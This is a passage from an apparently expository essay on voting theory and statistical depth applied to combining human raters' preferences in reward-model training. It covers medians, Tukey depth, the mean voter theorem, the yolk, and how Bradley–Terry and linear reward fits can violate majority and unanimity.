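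The procedure breaks down if a guess lands on a rater's point, because one of the distances is then zero. Vardi and Zhang repaired it with a test that adds together arrows of length 1, drawn from that point towards every rater elsewhere. The point is the geometric median if and only if the total's length is at most the number of raters at the point. In the example, (3, 3) passes with a total of 0.77, and (1, 2) fails with 1.91. If the point fails, the next guess lies part of the way from it to the weighted average of the other raters. Vardi and Zhang proved that the repaired procedure reaches the geometric median from any starting point.

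For the three specialists, symmetry gives the answer without any calculation. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also their average.

The medoid is the rater whose total distance to all the others is smallest. Its weights are those of a real person, whom a developer could ask about a difficult case. If three specialists each put all their weight on a different criterion, they are equally far apart, so all three are medoids and the developer would have to break the tie. Any choice would give a summary that puts weight on only one criterion. The medoid's total distance to the raters is never more than twice that of the geometric median.

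Computing time should rarely be the reason to choose one of these medians over another. According to Chen and Nason, the time needed to compute either the coordinate-wise or the geometric median grows in proportion to the number of raters times the number of criteria. Finding a medoid directly requires measuring the distance between every pair of raters, which means 499,500 distances for 1,000 raters.

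### Changing the units or the axes

A change of units doesn't change any rater's choices, so ideally it wouldn't change the summary either. Suppose a developer who scored caution out of 30 starts scoring it out of 10. Caution scores fall to a third of their previous values, so every rater's weight on caution has to triple to produce the same choices, and the caution specialist moves from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 3, 0).

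The coordinate-wise median passes this test, because tripling a list of numbers triples its median. The other two medians depend on distances, and the caution specialist is now much further from the helpfulness and brevity specialists than they are from each other.

A developer can also rotate the axes by replacing the criteria with combinations of them. For example, the new axes could be the total of the three weights, helpfulness minus caution, and helpfulness plus caution minus twice brevity. These axes are at right angles, so no distance changes. The specialists' median values on them are 1, 0 and 1, and the only weight vector with those values is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

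| Three specialists | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Medoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | (0, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Any of the three |
| After rescaling caution | (0, 0, 0) | (0.43, 0.13, 0.43) | Helpfulness or brevity specialist |
| After rotating the axes | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Any of the three |

All results in the table are in the original units. Rescaling caution reduced its weight in the geometric median from a third to about an eighth. Before rotation, the coordinate-wise median gave no weight to any criterion; afterward, it gave weight to helpfulness and caution but not brevity. Pairing the criteria differently would have left out helpfulness or caution instead.

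Brady and Chambers (2017), in *A spatial analogue of May's Theorem*, treat this dependence on the axes as a failure of neutrality, the requirement that a voting rule treat all options alike. The dependence can also arise by accident. Since the weights sum to 1, a developer might store only the weights on helpfulness and caution and calculate the weight on brevity as the remainder. The specialists' median on the two stored weights is (0, 0), which leaves a weight of 1 on brevity, so the summary now has the same weights as the brevity specialist.

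*The quarter median*, a paper on another of these generalisations, mentions averaging as one way to remove the coordinate-wise median's dependence on the axes. Averaging it over every possible rotation gives the projection median that Chen and Nason study, which still depends on the units. For the geometric median, Vardi and Zhang suggest first estimating how the points are spread and rescaling the space accordingly, so that the original units no longer matter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also stretch the space before taking a geometric median and then undo the stretch, but they choose the stretch to discourage dishonest reports. Even if a developer does none of this, the scale they use for each criterion determines how much it counts.

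### Raters whose weights differ in size

Weight vectors bring a further difficulty, because their length has no effect on what a rater prefers. The raters at (1, 2), (3, 3) and (9, 1) have helpfulness-to-caution ratios of 0.5, 1 and 9. With only two criteria, the rater with the median ratio, here the one at (3, 3), is decisive. The coordinate-wise median, however, is (3, 2). It combines one rater's helpfulness weight with another's caution weight, giving a ratio of 1.5 that no rater has.

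Suppose response A is 5 points more helpful than response B and 6 points less cautious. The summary at (3, 2) ranks A higher, since 3 × 5 = 15 is more than 2 × 6 = 12. The raters at (1, 2) and (3, 3) prefer B, so the summary's ranking differs from the majority's even though a decisive rater exists.

The geometric median happens to be correct here, at (3, 3), but it can also go wrong. Multiplying the first rater's weights by ten, to (10, 20), changes none of that rater's choices, yet it moves the geometric median to about (6.0, 3.9), a ratio of more than 1.5, and the coordinate-wise median to (9, 3), a ratio of 3. Both medians shift towards helpfulness, even though this rater favours caution.

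Dividing each rater's weights by their total gives (0.33, 0.67), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and all three medians are then (0.5, 0.5). This discards any information about intensity, though the size of a rater's weights is a doubtful measure of intensity.

With three or more criteria, dividing each rater's weights by their total does not remove the dependence on units. If the developer changes the caution scale as before and then makes every rater's weights sum to 1 again, the caution specialist returns to (0, 1, 0) and the geometric median returns to equal weights. These weights are equal only in the new units; in the old units, caution gets one seventh of the total. A decisive rater does not depend on units, because its definition refers only to choices.

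### Agreement with the total median

If an odd-sized pool has a total median, all three medians equal it once every rater's weights sum to 1. Statisticians call a population with a total median "halfspace symmetric", as in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey’s halfspace median* (2016).

A total median is also a coordinate-wise median. Every hyperplane through the total median, including those perpendicular to the axes, has at least half the raters on each side. So the total median's weight on helpfulness is a median of the raters' weights on helpfulness, and the same holds for every other criterion. If the number of raters is odd, each of these medians is unique.

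The total median is also the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to the raters' points. The distance between two points is proportional to the average distance between their projections onto a line, taken over lines in all directions. On every line, the total median's projection is a median of the raters' projections, so no other point has a smaller sum of projected distances. Since no point does better in any direction, none does better on average, or therefore in the sum of actual distances. This holds for pools of any size, as long as the points do not all lie on one line.

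In a pool with an odd number of raters, some rater is always at the total median. If that point is also the geometric median, no other point has a smaller total distance to the raters, so no other rater does either. The rater at the total median is therefore also the medoid.

With an even number of raters, these medians can differ even when a total median exists. Four raters with ideal points at (−1, −1), (3, 3), (1, −1) and (−2, 2) have both their total median and their geometric median at (0, 0), where the diagonals between them cross. The usual midpoint convention puts the coordinate-wise median at (0, 0.5). The medoid must be one of the four raters' points, so it can't be at (0, 0) either.

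Buechel (2014) proved a related result that does not rely on straight-line distance, for single-peaked preferences on a large class of spaces, including grids. If one option beats all the others in pairwise votes, it is the median, suitably defined for the space.

It is reasonable to require any substitute for a decisive rater to agree with the total median. A summary that differs from the decisive rater will lose votes unnecessarily, as the mean did in the earlier examples with two criteria. *Deepest Voting* (Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar requirement in its definition of a depth function, which measures how central a point is. If the distribution has a centre of symmetry, the deepest point must be that centre.

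The medians can also stay in place when a small change leaves no rater decisive. In the earlier example, four raters surrounded a fifth at the centre, and one of the four moved from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1). The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the medoid all remain at the central rater's position after the move. That rater can now lose a vote, but only to responses very close to the centre.

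This is still a weak test because it doesn't cover pools far from having a total median. For the specialists, the three medians give completely different answers. Agreement is a reason to prefer a median to the mean, but a developer can't use it to choose among the medians.

### Medians of weights and medians of scores

So far, the raters have agreed about how helpful, cautious and brief each response is, and have disagreed only about how much each quality matters. Real raters disagree about both. A developer might therefore ask them to judge each criterion separately, take the median judgement on each one, and combine the results. This differs from taking the median of their weights, and the result can conflict with what most raters prefer overall.

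Suppose three raters mark which of two responses does better on each criterion, and each of them prefers the response that wins more criteria.

| Rater | More helpful | More cautious | Briefer | Prefers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | A |
| Second | A | B | A | A |
| Third | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | A | B | B | A |

Two of the three raters prefer A, but B wins two of the three criteria by majority. Political scientists call this kind of conflict the Ostrogorski paradox. Taking the median of the raters' weights would not resolve it, because all three raters give the criteria equal weight.

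Which result the developer should follow depends on what the raters' judgements are for. A word count would settle which response is shorter. If it is B, the second rater made a mistake, and correcting it would change that rater's overall preference, and therefore the majority's, to B. In that case the criterion-by-criterion result was the better guide. But if the marks express what each rater wants from a response, there is no error to correct, and overruling two of the three raters is harder to defend.

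The same thing can happen with numerical scores for whole responses. Suppose one rater gives A 9 and B 8, another gives A 3 and B 2, and a third gives A 4 and B 7. Two of the three prefer A, but B has the higher median score, 7 to A's 4. Both medians come from the third rater, the only one who prefers B, and they don't reflect that the other two scored A higher.

For elections of this type, Aubin and colleagues treat each voter as a point whose coordinates are the voter's grades for the candidates. They find the most central point and elect the candidate with the highest grade there. The central point is an imaginary voter, like a constructed rater, but it has grades for particular candidates instead of weights that would apply to any candidate. In one of their examples, nine voters grade two candidates between 0 and 1. The median grades are 0.45 and 0.64, so the second candidate wins, and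 five of the nine voters prefer that candidate. The first has a slightly higher mean. Aubin and colleagues also show that the methods they study, including medians, can fail to elect a candidate who would beat every other in pairwise votes.

Their analysis still gives a reason to take medians of scores one response at a time. They prove that a candidate's summary grade is independent of the grades given to other candidates if and only if the method works candidate by candidate. A geometric median of the raters' scores does not work this way, so a third response could affect the comparison between A and B. Medians of weights avoid this problem because the developer fixes the weight vector before seeing any responses.

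### Choosing what to vote on

If the coordinate-wise median depends on the axes, a developer could try to choose good ones. *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) studies this choice for voters with ideal points. Its main example is the US Congress, which used to vote on appropriations one at a time, and total spending was whatever they added up to. Since a 1974 reform, it has had to vote on total spending first and then on how to divide it. With two budgets, this is the same as rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that the issues become the sum of the budgets and the difference between them.

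Response length is a comparable case for raters. Each rater might prefer a certain number of words for the answer itself and another for its caveats. A developer can take the median of each, or take the median total and the median difference and calculate the two lengths from those.

Gershkov and colleagues measure each voter's loss as the squared distance between the outcome and the voter's ideal point. The mean of the ideal points minimises the average loss, so they use it as the benchmark. (They do not recommend simply adopting the mean, because voters could shift it by exaggerating.) Let V be the average loss at the mean, which equals the sum of the variances on the two issues, and let D be the distance from the mean to the coordinate-wise median. With a very large number of voters, the median's relative efficiency is

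V / (V + D²).

Rotating the axes does not change V or the mean, but it can change the median, so good axes are those that bring the median close to the mean.

In one example, many raters want little of each item and a few want a lot. The two preferences are independent, and each follows an exponential distribution. If raters want an average of 100 words of answer and 100 of caveats, the median is about 69 words for each. Taking the medians of the total and the difference instead gives a total of about 168 words and a difference of zero, or 84 words of each. This raises efficiency from about 91% to 97%. Because both preferences have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric about zero, so its median equals its mean. The only remaining gap between median and mean is in the total.

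The improvement is fairly general when the two preferences are independent. Gershkov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the shape of the distributions, the original axes are a local minimum of welfare, so a small rotation in either direction increases welfare. They also show how inefficient the coordinate-wise median can be.

| Distribution of ideal points on two issues | Axes | Efficiency at least |
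|---|---|---|
| Any, with finite variance | Any | 50% |
| Single-peaked on every axis | Any | 62.5% |
| Independent and identical | Sum and difference | 66.7% |
| Independent, identical and log-concave | Sum and difference | 88% |

A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The bell curve and the uniform and exponential distributions are log-concave, but the distribution of a pool with two separate camps is not. At 88% efficiency, the average loss is about 14% above the smallest possible. The guaranteed efficiency rises with the number of issues, reaching 93.4% with four and approaching 100% as more are added, at least for the numbers of issues where suitable axes exist.

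A 45-degree rotation can make the result worse. Gershkov and colleagues describe a population in which 40% of voters want 0 of an item, 30% want 0.45 and 30% want 1, independently for each of two items. The median for each item is 0.45, close to the mean of 0.435. The median total is 1, compared with a mean of 0.87, so rotating reduces efficiency from 99.9% to 97.6%. The guarantees also assume that voters care equally about both issues. If they all care much more about one of them, the guarantee for independent preferences falls towards 50%, because rotating doesn't help when only one issue matters much.

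The order of decisions can matter too. In *Order Independence in Sequential, Issue-by-Issue Voting* (2025), Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi prove that, for voters who judge by ordinary distance, the order makes no difference if and only if the issues are at right angles. Total length and answer length are not at right angles. In the example above, settling the total first gives 84 words for both, while settling the answer first gives 69 for both.

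With three or more criteria, all raters may prefer another option to the coordinate-wise median. If (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are three raters' ideal points instead of their weights, the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each ideal point. All three raters would prefer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is only 0.82 away from each. This cannot happen with two criteria and an odd number of raters.

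The 88% figure is probably too optimistic for real raters. It holds only if preferences on the two criteria are independent and have the same distribution, but people who want more caution may well want a less detailed answer. It also measures closeness to the mean, not agreement with the majority. In the exponential example, about 55% of raters would prefer the rotated median, 84 words each of answer and caveats, to 69 words of each. But about 54% would prefer 69 words of answer and 84 of caveats to the rotated median.

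## How large a majority can overrule the summary

When no rater is decisive, every summary can be outvoted by some majority, and losing to 90% of the pool is worse than losing to 51%. Half-space depth measures how large that majority can be. A closed half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, plus the hyperplane itself. The depth of a point is the smallest share of raters in any closed half-space that contains it.

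If a summary has depth q, no majority larger than 1 − q can overrule it. Suppose a share m of the pool prefers A to B and a rater at the summary's position does not. That position then lies in the closed half-space of raters who prefer B or are indifferent. This half-space contains 1 − m of the pool, and by the definition of depth it contains at least q, so m is at most 1 − q. If the pool is finite and responses can vary freely, some comparison reaches this limit exactly. A total median is a summary with depth at least one half.

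In the earlier pool, 40% of raters put 0.1 of their weight on caution, 25% put 0.3 and 35% put 0.8. The average rater has a depth of 35%, because only 35% of raters put more weight on caution than the average. The depth is 40% at 0.1 and 60% at 0.3.

With more dimensions, the comparison that turns the most raters against the summary may involve more than one criterion. Suppose raters' ideal points for length and formality are spread evenly over a square, from 0 to 1 on each scale. Nagy, Schütt and Werner (2018), in *Data depth and floating body*, give the depth at (x, y) as 2 · min(x, 1 − x) · min(y, 1 − y). The centre has depth 1/2. A summary at (1/4, 1/4) has depth 1/8, so a single comparison can set seven eighths of the raters against it, even though a quarter of them want shorter responses and a quarter want less formal ones. That comparison is between a short, casual response and a longer,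 more formal one.

The half-space median, or Tukey median, is a point of greatest depth. The statistician John Tukey popularised the idea in 1975. Voting theorists arrived at the same idea through the Simpson–Kramer score. *Production in Incomplete Markets*, by Crès and Tvede, defines a proposal's score as the largest share of voters who would back any single challenger against it. For ideal-point voters, this score is 1 minus the depth, so the proposal with the lowest score is a Tukey median.

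Depth depends only on how comparisons split the pool of raters, so it avoids the geometric median's sensitivity to how each axis is scaled. Rescaling the caution axis or rotating the axes moves the raters and the summary together and leaves the depth unchanged.

### What every pool guarantees

The centerpoint theorem states that in k dimensions some point always has depth at least 1/(k + 1). *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) credits the first proof to Richard Rado in 1947. The usual proof uses Helly's theorem, which is about convex sets (sets with no dents or holes). Helly's theorem states that if every k + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets in k dimensions share a point, then all the sets in the family share a point.

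Each closed half-space that holds more than kn/(k + 1) of the n raters leaves out fewer than n/(k + 1). Any k + 1 of these half-spaces together leave out fewer than n raters, so at least one rater lies in all of them. A finite pool can be split in only finitely many ways, so Helly's theorem applies and gives a point p that lies in every such half-space. Every closed half-space containing p then holds at least n/(k + 1) raters. Otherwise, the raters outside it, more than kn/(k + 1) of them, would fit in a closed half-space that excludes p, which contradicts the choice of p.

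Three criteria whose weights sum to 1 leave two free dimensions, so some summary is guaranteed a depth of at least 1/3. For the three specialists, 1/3 is also the maximum, and every point in their triangle, including the corners, has exactly that depth. The whole triangle is therefore the Tukey median, and a two-thirds majority can overrule any summary. Depth gives a developer no reason to prefer equal weights to the brevity specialist's weights, although equal weights look like the fairer compromise.

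Joseph Greenberg described the same worst case for elections in 1979. Crès and Ünver (2005) explain his construction in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*. It puts one voter at each corner of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. From any position inside the simplex, moving straight towards one face pleases every voter except the one at the opposite corner. In k dimensions, only a rule that requires more than k/(k + 1) of the votes for a change can keep any position safe, which means more than two thirds in two dimensions and more than 90% in nine.

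The problem is worse if the "criteria" are a reward model's learned features. Suppose 1,000 raters have weight vectors over 4,096 features. If the vectors are in general position, they are the corners of a simplex, and no point has a depth above 1/1,000. So for any summary, there is a conceivable comparison on which 999 of the 1,000 raters disagree with it.

Such a comparison may need a pair of responses that no model would produce. Crès and Ünver study elections where voters disagree along many dimensions but candidates can differ along only a few. If those directions are drawn uniformly at random, Greenberg's worst case almost surely becomes a nearly symmetric pool as the number of dimensions grows, and no candidate can beat the mean voter by simple majority. Model responses may also differ in far fewer ways than their features allow. But these directions are unlikely to be random with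 respect to the raters, since developers collect feedback on the qualities that people disagree about.

### The mean voter theorem

The centerpoint guarantee is weak because it has to cover pools concentrated at a few distant corners. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff asked how much better a summary does if opinion is spread more smoothly. In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), they note that without restrictions on preferences, cycles can occur under any rule short of unanimity, and they prove that a 64% rule eliminates cycles when voters' attitudes are similar enough. Their mean voter theorem, published in 1991, holds under much more general conditions and identifies the mean voter's favourite as a position that is safe under a 64% rule.

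The theorem requires every comparison to divide the raters along a hyperplane, as it does with both weight vectors and ideal points. It also requires the density of the rater pool to be concave in a weak sense. The best-known case is a log-concave density. If such a density is 4 at one position and 1 at another, it must be at least 2 halfway between them. Log-concavity rules out a dip between two peaks and requires the density to fall off at least exponentially in the tails.

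Crès and Tvede restate the bound for a density f that is ν-concave on a bounded convex region, which for positive ν means that f raised to the power ν is concave. A hyperplane through the mean then leaves at most

1 − (a/(a + 1))^a, where a = k + 1/ν,

of the pool on either side. A uniform density satisfies the condition for every ν, however large, so the 1/ν term disappears and the bound becomes 1 − (k/(k + 1))^k. As ν approaches 0, which is the log-concave case, a grows without limit and the bound approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% is this figure rounded up.

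| Criteria (weights sum to 1) | Free dimensions k | Largest majority against the Tukey median, any pool | Largest majority against the mean, uniform pool on a convex set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% (5/9) |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 57.8% (37/64) |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 61.3% |
| 101 | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The proof reduces the problem to one dimension. For any direction, let F(x) be the share of the pool whose position along it is at or below x. By a theorem of András Prékopa and Christer Borell, projecting the raters onto that direction preserves the concavity of the density. In particular, if the density is log-concave in k dimensions, log F is concave.

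*Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures* (Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues, 2025) finishes the argument with Jensen's inequality. Because log F is concave, its value at the mean rater is at least its average over all raters. F gives each rater's rank in the line as a share of the pool, and these ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average of log F is −1. F at the mean is therefore at least 1/e, which means that at least 1/e of the pool, or about 36.8%, lies at or before the mean rater in the line. Reversing the direction gives the same result for the other side.

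For a uniform pool on a convex set, F^(1/k) is concave. The average of r^(1/k) for r from 0 to 1 is k/(k + 1), so F at the mean is at least (k/(k + 1))^k. This is Grünbaum's inequality, which geometers knew by 1960.

No summary can improve on the uniform bound in every pool. Nagy and colleagues note that a pool spread evenly over a simplex reaches the bound exactly, even at its deepest point. The triangle of all weightings of three criteria, where a 5/9 majority could overrule the centre, was one example. In some other pools, the mean is a worse choice than the Tukey median. If preferred lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 words, about 63% of raters want fewer than 100 words and can overrule the mean rater, whereas the median rater, who wants 69 words, is decisive.

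The theorem also suggests a safeguard against cycles for a developer who tests each new version of a model against the current one. If a new version must win more than 64% of the pool to replace the old one, and the pool meets the theorem's conditions, the mean rater also prefers every replacement. But the developer will sometimes keep a version that 60% of raters want to replace.

### Where the mean loses its protection

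Separate camps break the concavity condition because hardly any raters have weights between them. Suppose 90% of raters put 0.2 of their weight on caution and 10% put 0.9. The mean is 0.27, so 90% of raters disagree with the mean on a comparison that divides the pool between 0.2 and 0.27. Every member of the larger camp is decisive in this pool, so this problem affects only the mean.

A developer might not notice the camps, because errors in estimating raters' weights blur the gaps between groups. If the errors follow a bell curve, two camps less than two of its standard deviations apart merge into a single log-concave distribution. The estimated pool would then meet the theorem's condition even though the real pool does not.

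Heavy tails weaken the bound even if there is only one peak, because a few extreme raters can pull the mean away from the rest. The general bound depends on a number s, which is 1/k for a uniform pool on a convex set, 0 for a log-concave pool and negative for pools with heavier tails. The depth of the mean is at least (1/(1 + s))^(1/s). This minimum is a quarter at s = −1/2, so a 75% majority might overrule the mean. Fradelizi and colleagues show that no such bound exists for s of −1 or below, where nearly the whole pool can lie on one side of the mean. Heavy tails seem more likely to affect ideal points such as preferred length, which has no natural maximum, than weights that sum to 1.

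Weights have a different weakness, because the log-concavity condition depends on the units. If a pool is uniform over all weightings of three criteria and the developer changes the scale for caution, then makes the weights sum to 1 again, the new density is no longer log-concave and the mean rater changes. The guarantee therefore applies to the mean in some units but not necessarily in others, whereas a given rater's depth is the same in all units.

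An ordinary member of the pool does not have this protection either. *Half-space depth of log-concave probability measures* (2022) shows that the average depth of a randomly chosen member shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. In a bell-shaped pool with nine free dimensions, a typical rater is about three standard deviations from the mean, and more than 99% of the pool disagrees with that rater on some comparison. Picking one rater at random is therefore a poor way to represent the pool when there are many criteria, even if the mean is perfectly central.

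### How much the majority gains

Depth depends on how many raters disagree with a summary, but not on how strongly. In the five-rater example, when one rater moved slightly, the central rater's depth fell from 3/5 to 2/5, but the majority that could then overrule the central rater gained almost nothing from overruling them.

The yolk adds this missing information about distance. In more than two dimensions, median hyperplanes take the place of median lines, and the yolk is the smallest ball that touches all of them. *Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines* (Gudmundsson and Wong, 2019) describes the yolk's centre as a generalisation of the voting equilibrium. Let r be the yolk's radius.

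Suppose a developer uses the yolk's centre as the summary of an odd number of ideal-point raters, and a majority prefers A to B but a rater at the centre would prefer B. The median hyperplane parallel to the cut between A and B must lie on A's side of the cut, while the centre lies on B's side. The cut therefore runs between the centre and that median hyperplane, which is within r of the centre, so the cut is also within r. This means the summary can disagree with the majority only when A and B are almost equally far from the centre, with distances that differ by less than 2r.

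After the small move in the five-rater example, the yolk's radius r is about 0.025, so a majority can prefer the response farther from the yolk's centre only when the two responses' distances from it differ by less than 0.05. When three raters' ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the yolk is the triangle's inscribed circle, and its radius is half the distance from the centre to each rater. A majority can then prefer a response that is clearly farther from the centre than the alternative.

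A small yolk also narrows the choice of training target. Political scientists say that x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats, which makes y hard to defend as a choice. Miller notes that every uncovered option lies within 4r of the yolk's centre. The centre covers any option further out, because such an option can beat only options more than 2r from the centre, and the centre beats every option that far away.

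The yolk has two drawbacks compared with depth. Its size depends on the units the developer uses for each criterion, and its radius r is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart responses typically are. A radius of 0.025 is negligible if responses usually differ by 1, but not if they differ by 0.03.

### The cost of computing depth and the yolk

It is comparatively cheap to find out whether an odd pool has a total median. Chan, Har-Peled and Jones (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth*, cite a method whose running time grows as kn log n for n raters in k dimensions. If there is no total median, finding a Tukey median or the yolk takes much longer. Chan and colleagues' own algorithms do either in an expected time proportional to

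n^(k−1) + n log n,

with a constant that usually grows exponentially with k. For 1,000 raters and three criteria, this is on the order of 10,000 steps. For ten criteria, the first term alone is 10²⁴. They think that the Tukey median algorithm is probably close to the best possible.

Checking a summary that the developer has already chosen is not much easier. According to *Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (2015), the first algorithms for the depth of a given point in more than two dimensions took time proportional to n^(k−1) log n. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) notes that the problem is NP-complete if the number of criteria can grow with the pool, so no known method is fast in every case.

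Approximations are of limited help. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems* describes a much faster way to find a point with at least n/(4(k + 1)³) raters in every closed half-space that contains it. With 1,000 raters (n) and nine free dimensions (k), this bound is 0.25, so it guarantees only one rater. A common shortcut for the yolk considers only the median hyperplanes that pass through as many raters' points as possible, but *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (2024) finds that the resulting ball can be a poor approximation.

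Another approach is to draw random directions, split the pool through the summary at right angles to each one, and keep the smallest share found. This can miss the worst cut, so it may overestimate the depth, though never underestimate it, and make a summary look safer than it is. Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira (2023), in *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth*, studied the method for raters drawn from a log-concave distribution with the same spread in every direction. They found that polynomially many directions in the dimension are enough for points with depth near one half or near zero. For points in between, which probably include most summaries worth checking, an accurate estimate requires exponentially many directions.

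A developer can avoid much of this computation by testing the summary only on pairs of responses that a model has produced. With 1,000 raters' estimated weights and 10,000 pairs, finding the largest majority that overrules a given summary takes ten million simple checks, which a laptop can do in seconds. The result is a lower limit on the largest possible opposing majority, since a larger one might oppose the summary on an untested pair.

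## What standard reward training returns instead

A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons summarizes the pool of raters, even if the developer never computes a median. The responses it ranks highest depend on how the developer collects the comparisons and how freely the model can assign scores. Even when the pool has a decisive rater, standard training often returns something other than that rater's preferences.

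### Ranking by win rate

Suppose the reward model can give each response any score, and the developer knows what share of the pool prefers each response to each of the others. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then rank the responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from the same list.

Halpern and colleagues' proof starts from the best fit, where the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, must equal the observed one. Otherwise a small change in that response's score would improve the fit. Every response faces the same opponents, so its predicted win rate depends only on its score and rises with it. A response with a higher observed win rate therefore has a higher score. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying identity in 1929.

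*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with five raters to show that this ranking can differ from the majority's. The raters choose among colours, but the same preferences arise when three raters care only about helpfulness and two care only about caution.

| Response | Helpful | Cautious | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Total |
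|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Three of the five raters are identical helpfulness raters, so each of those three is decisive, and each would choose A. The fitted scores rank B first, about 0.31 above A, and A is about 1.24 above C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of choices between A and B will favour B, but only 40% do.

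Response C causes the reversal, even though every rater prefers B to C. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have scored about 0.4 higher. But B comes first whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the responses sampled for comparison. Language models often produce several near-copies of the same answer, so the mix of sampled responses can be fairly arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity between responses.

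B is a defensible choice because no rater puts it last, whereas two put A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour this kind of broad acceptability over narrow majority support. The usual criticism is that they also favour blandness. Because B scores higher than A, training the language model on the scores raises B's probability by a larger factor than A's.

The fitted scores also match those of a constructed rater. The three responses do not lie on one line, so a linear reward can produce the scores exactly, with weights of about 0.93 on helpfulness and 0.62 on caution. Caution gets 40% of the total weight, which is almost exactly what the average rater gives it, while the decisive raters give it no weight.

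### When the reward has to be linear

Ranking by win rate at least respects unanimity, also called Pareto optimality. If every rater prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every other opponent and beats b head to head, so a has the higher win rate. Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards can violate unanimity.

Their theorem covers any method that adds a penalty ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) for each rater who prefers a to b and then minimises the total. ℓ must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex, and it must fall below its value at zero somewhere. Bradley–Terry fitting, the exponential loss and the hinge loss all satisfy these conditions. For every such loss, there is a pool for which the linear reward violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Their example already uses complete rankings from every rater and compares all pairs equally often,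 so collecting more comparisons of the same responses would not help.

The example starts with three responses and two criteria, length and formality. In it, 60% of raters prefer long, formal responses, with weights (1, 1). The other 40% prefer short responses and don't care about formality, with weights (−1, 0).

| Response | Length | Formality | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted score |
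|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Response b wins 40% of its comparisons with a and 60% of those with c, so the Bradley–Terry fit places b's score halfway between theirs. Response a has one more unit of length than b, while b has one more unit each of length and formality than c. Because the two gaps in score are equal, formality must have a weight of 0.

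Next, add a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b are 0.01 shorter than the originals, and the copy of c is 0.01 shorter and 0.02 more formal. Both camps prefer this copy to c. But the copies barely change the fitted weights, so the reward model still scores c higher, against the preference of every rater. Since the larger camp has more than half the pool, its members are decisive, and the reward model disagrees with them too. (Ge and colleagues place the copy of c slightly differently. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out that one vector in their proof is wrong, but that correcting it saves the theorem.)

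Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. If all raters agreed, the fit could keep improving as the weights grew. When raters disagree, a large gap in score between two responses adds a large loss whichever response scores higher, and this limits the weights. Within that limit, the fit favors the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are frequent or between very different responses. The comparison between c and its copy is rare and between similar responses, so it has little influence on the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that a fixed limit on the length of the weight vector can cause the same failure with a single rater.

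The error looks negligible in the training data, where c and its copy are almost the same, but the reward model will apply the same weights to new responses. Both camps would prefer a response one unit shorter and two units more formal than c, yet the fitted model would score it about 0.27 lower.

### More flexible reward models

Replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial does not guarantee unanimity or majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the raters linear and, for every degree d, construct a pool of three raters and a list of d(d + 1) + 2 responses (4 for degree one, 112 for degree ten) on which the best-fitting polynomial of that degree violates both properties. The result holds for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

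In the construction, two raters care only about criterion x and one cares only about criterion y. Almost all responses lie along a trade-off in which every gain in x comes with a larger loss in y. The two raters who want more x therefore prefer responses with a lower total of x and y, and the responses are placed so that −x − y is the only polynomial of degree d that reproduces the best possible scores. The remaining two responses are very close together, at (0, 0) and (δ, δ), where δ is small and positive. All three raters prefer the second, which is better on both criteria, but the fitted reward is close to −x − y and ranks it lower.

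They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. For every width of two or more, the best-fitting network violates unanimity for some list of responses and some limit on the size of its parameters. The length of the list grows roughly with the cube of the width. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

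These theorems are weaker than they may sound, because the list of responses depends on the reward model. A sufficiently large network could give every response on any fixed list its own score, and would then rank them by win rate again. The theorems also don't establish how often such lists occur in practice. But the mechanism is plausible. If two good qualities nearly always trade off in the training data, a reward model can fit the data well by penalising one of them, and will then misjudge the rare response that has more of both.

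### Evenly spread comparisons

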